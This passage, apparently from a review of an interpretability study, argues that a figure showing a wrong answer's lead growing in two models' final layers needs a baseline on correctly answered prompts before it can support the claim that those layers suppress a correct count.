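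The most important omission is a baseline showing the same curve for prompts the models answer correctly. If the right answer's lead grows just as sharply on those prompts, the last layers may be strengthening whichever answer is already ahead. If the gap grows only on wrong answers, suppression becomes more plausible. Drawing this curve would require no new training. Without it, the figure is good evidence that the wrong answer's lead grows late in these two models, but not that the last layers suppress a correct count.
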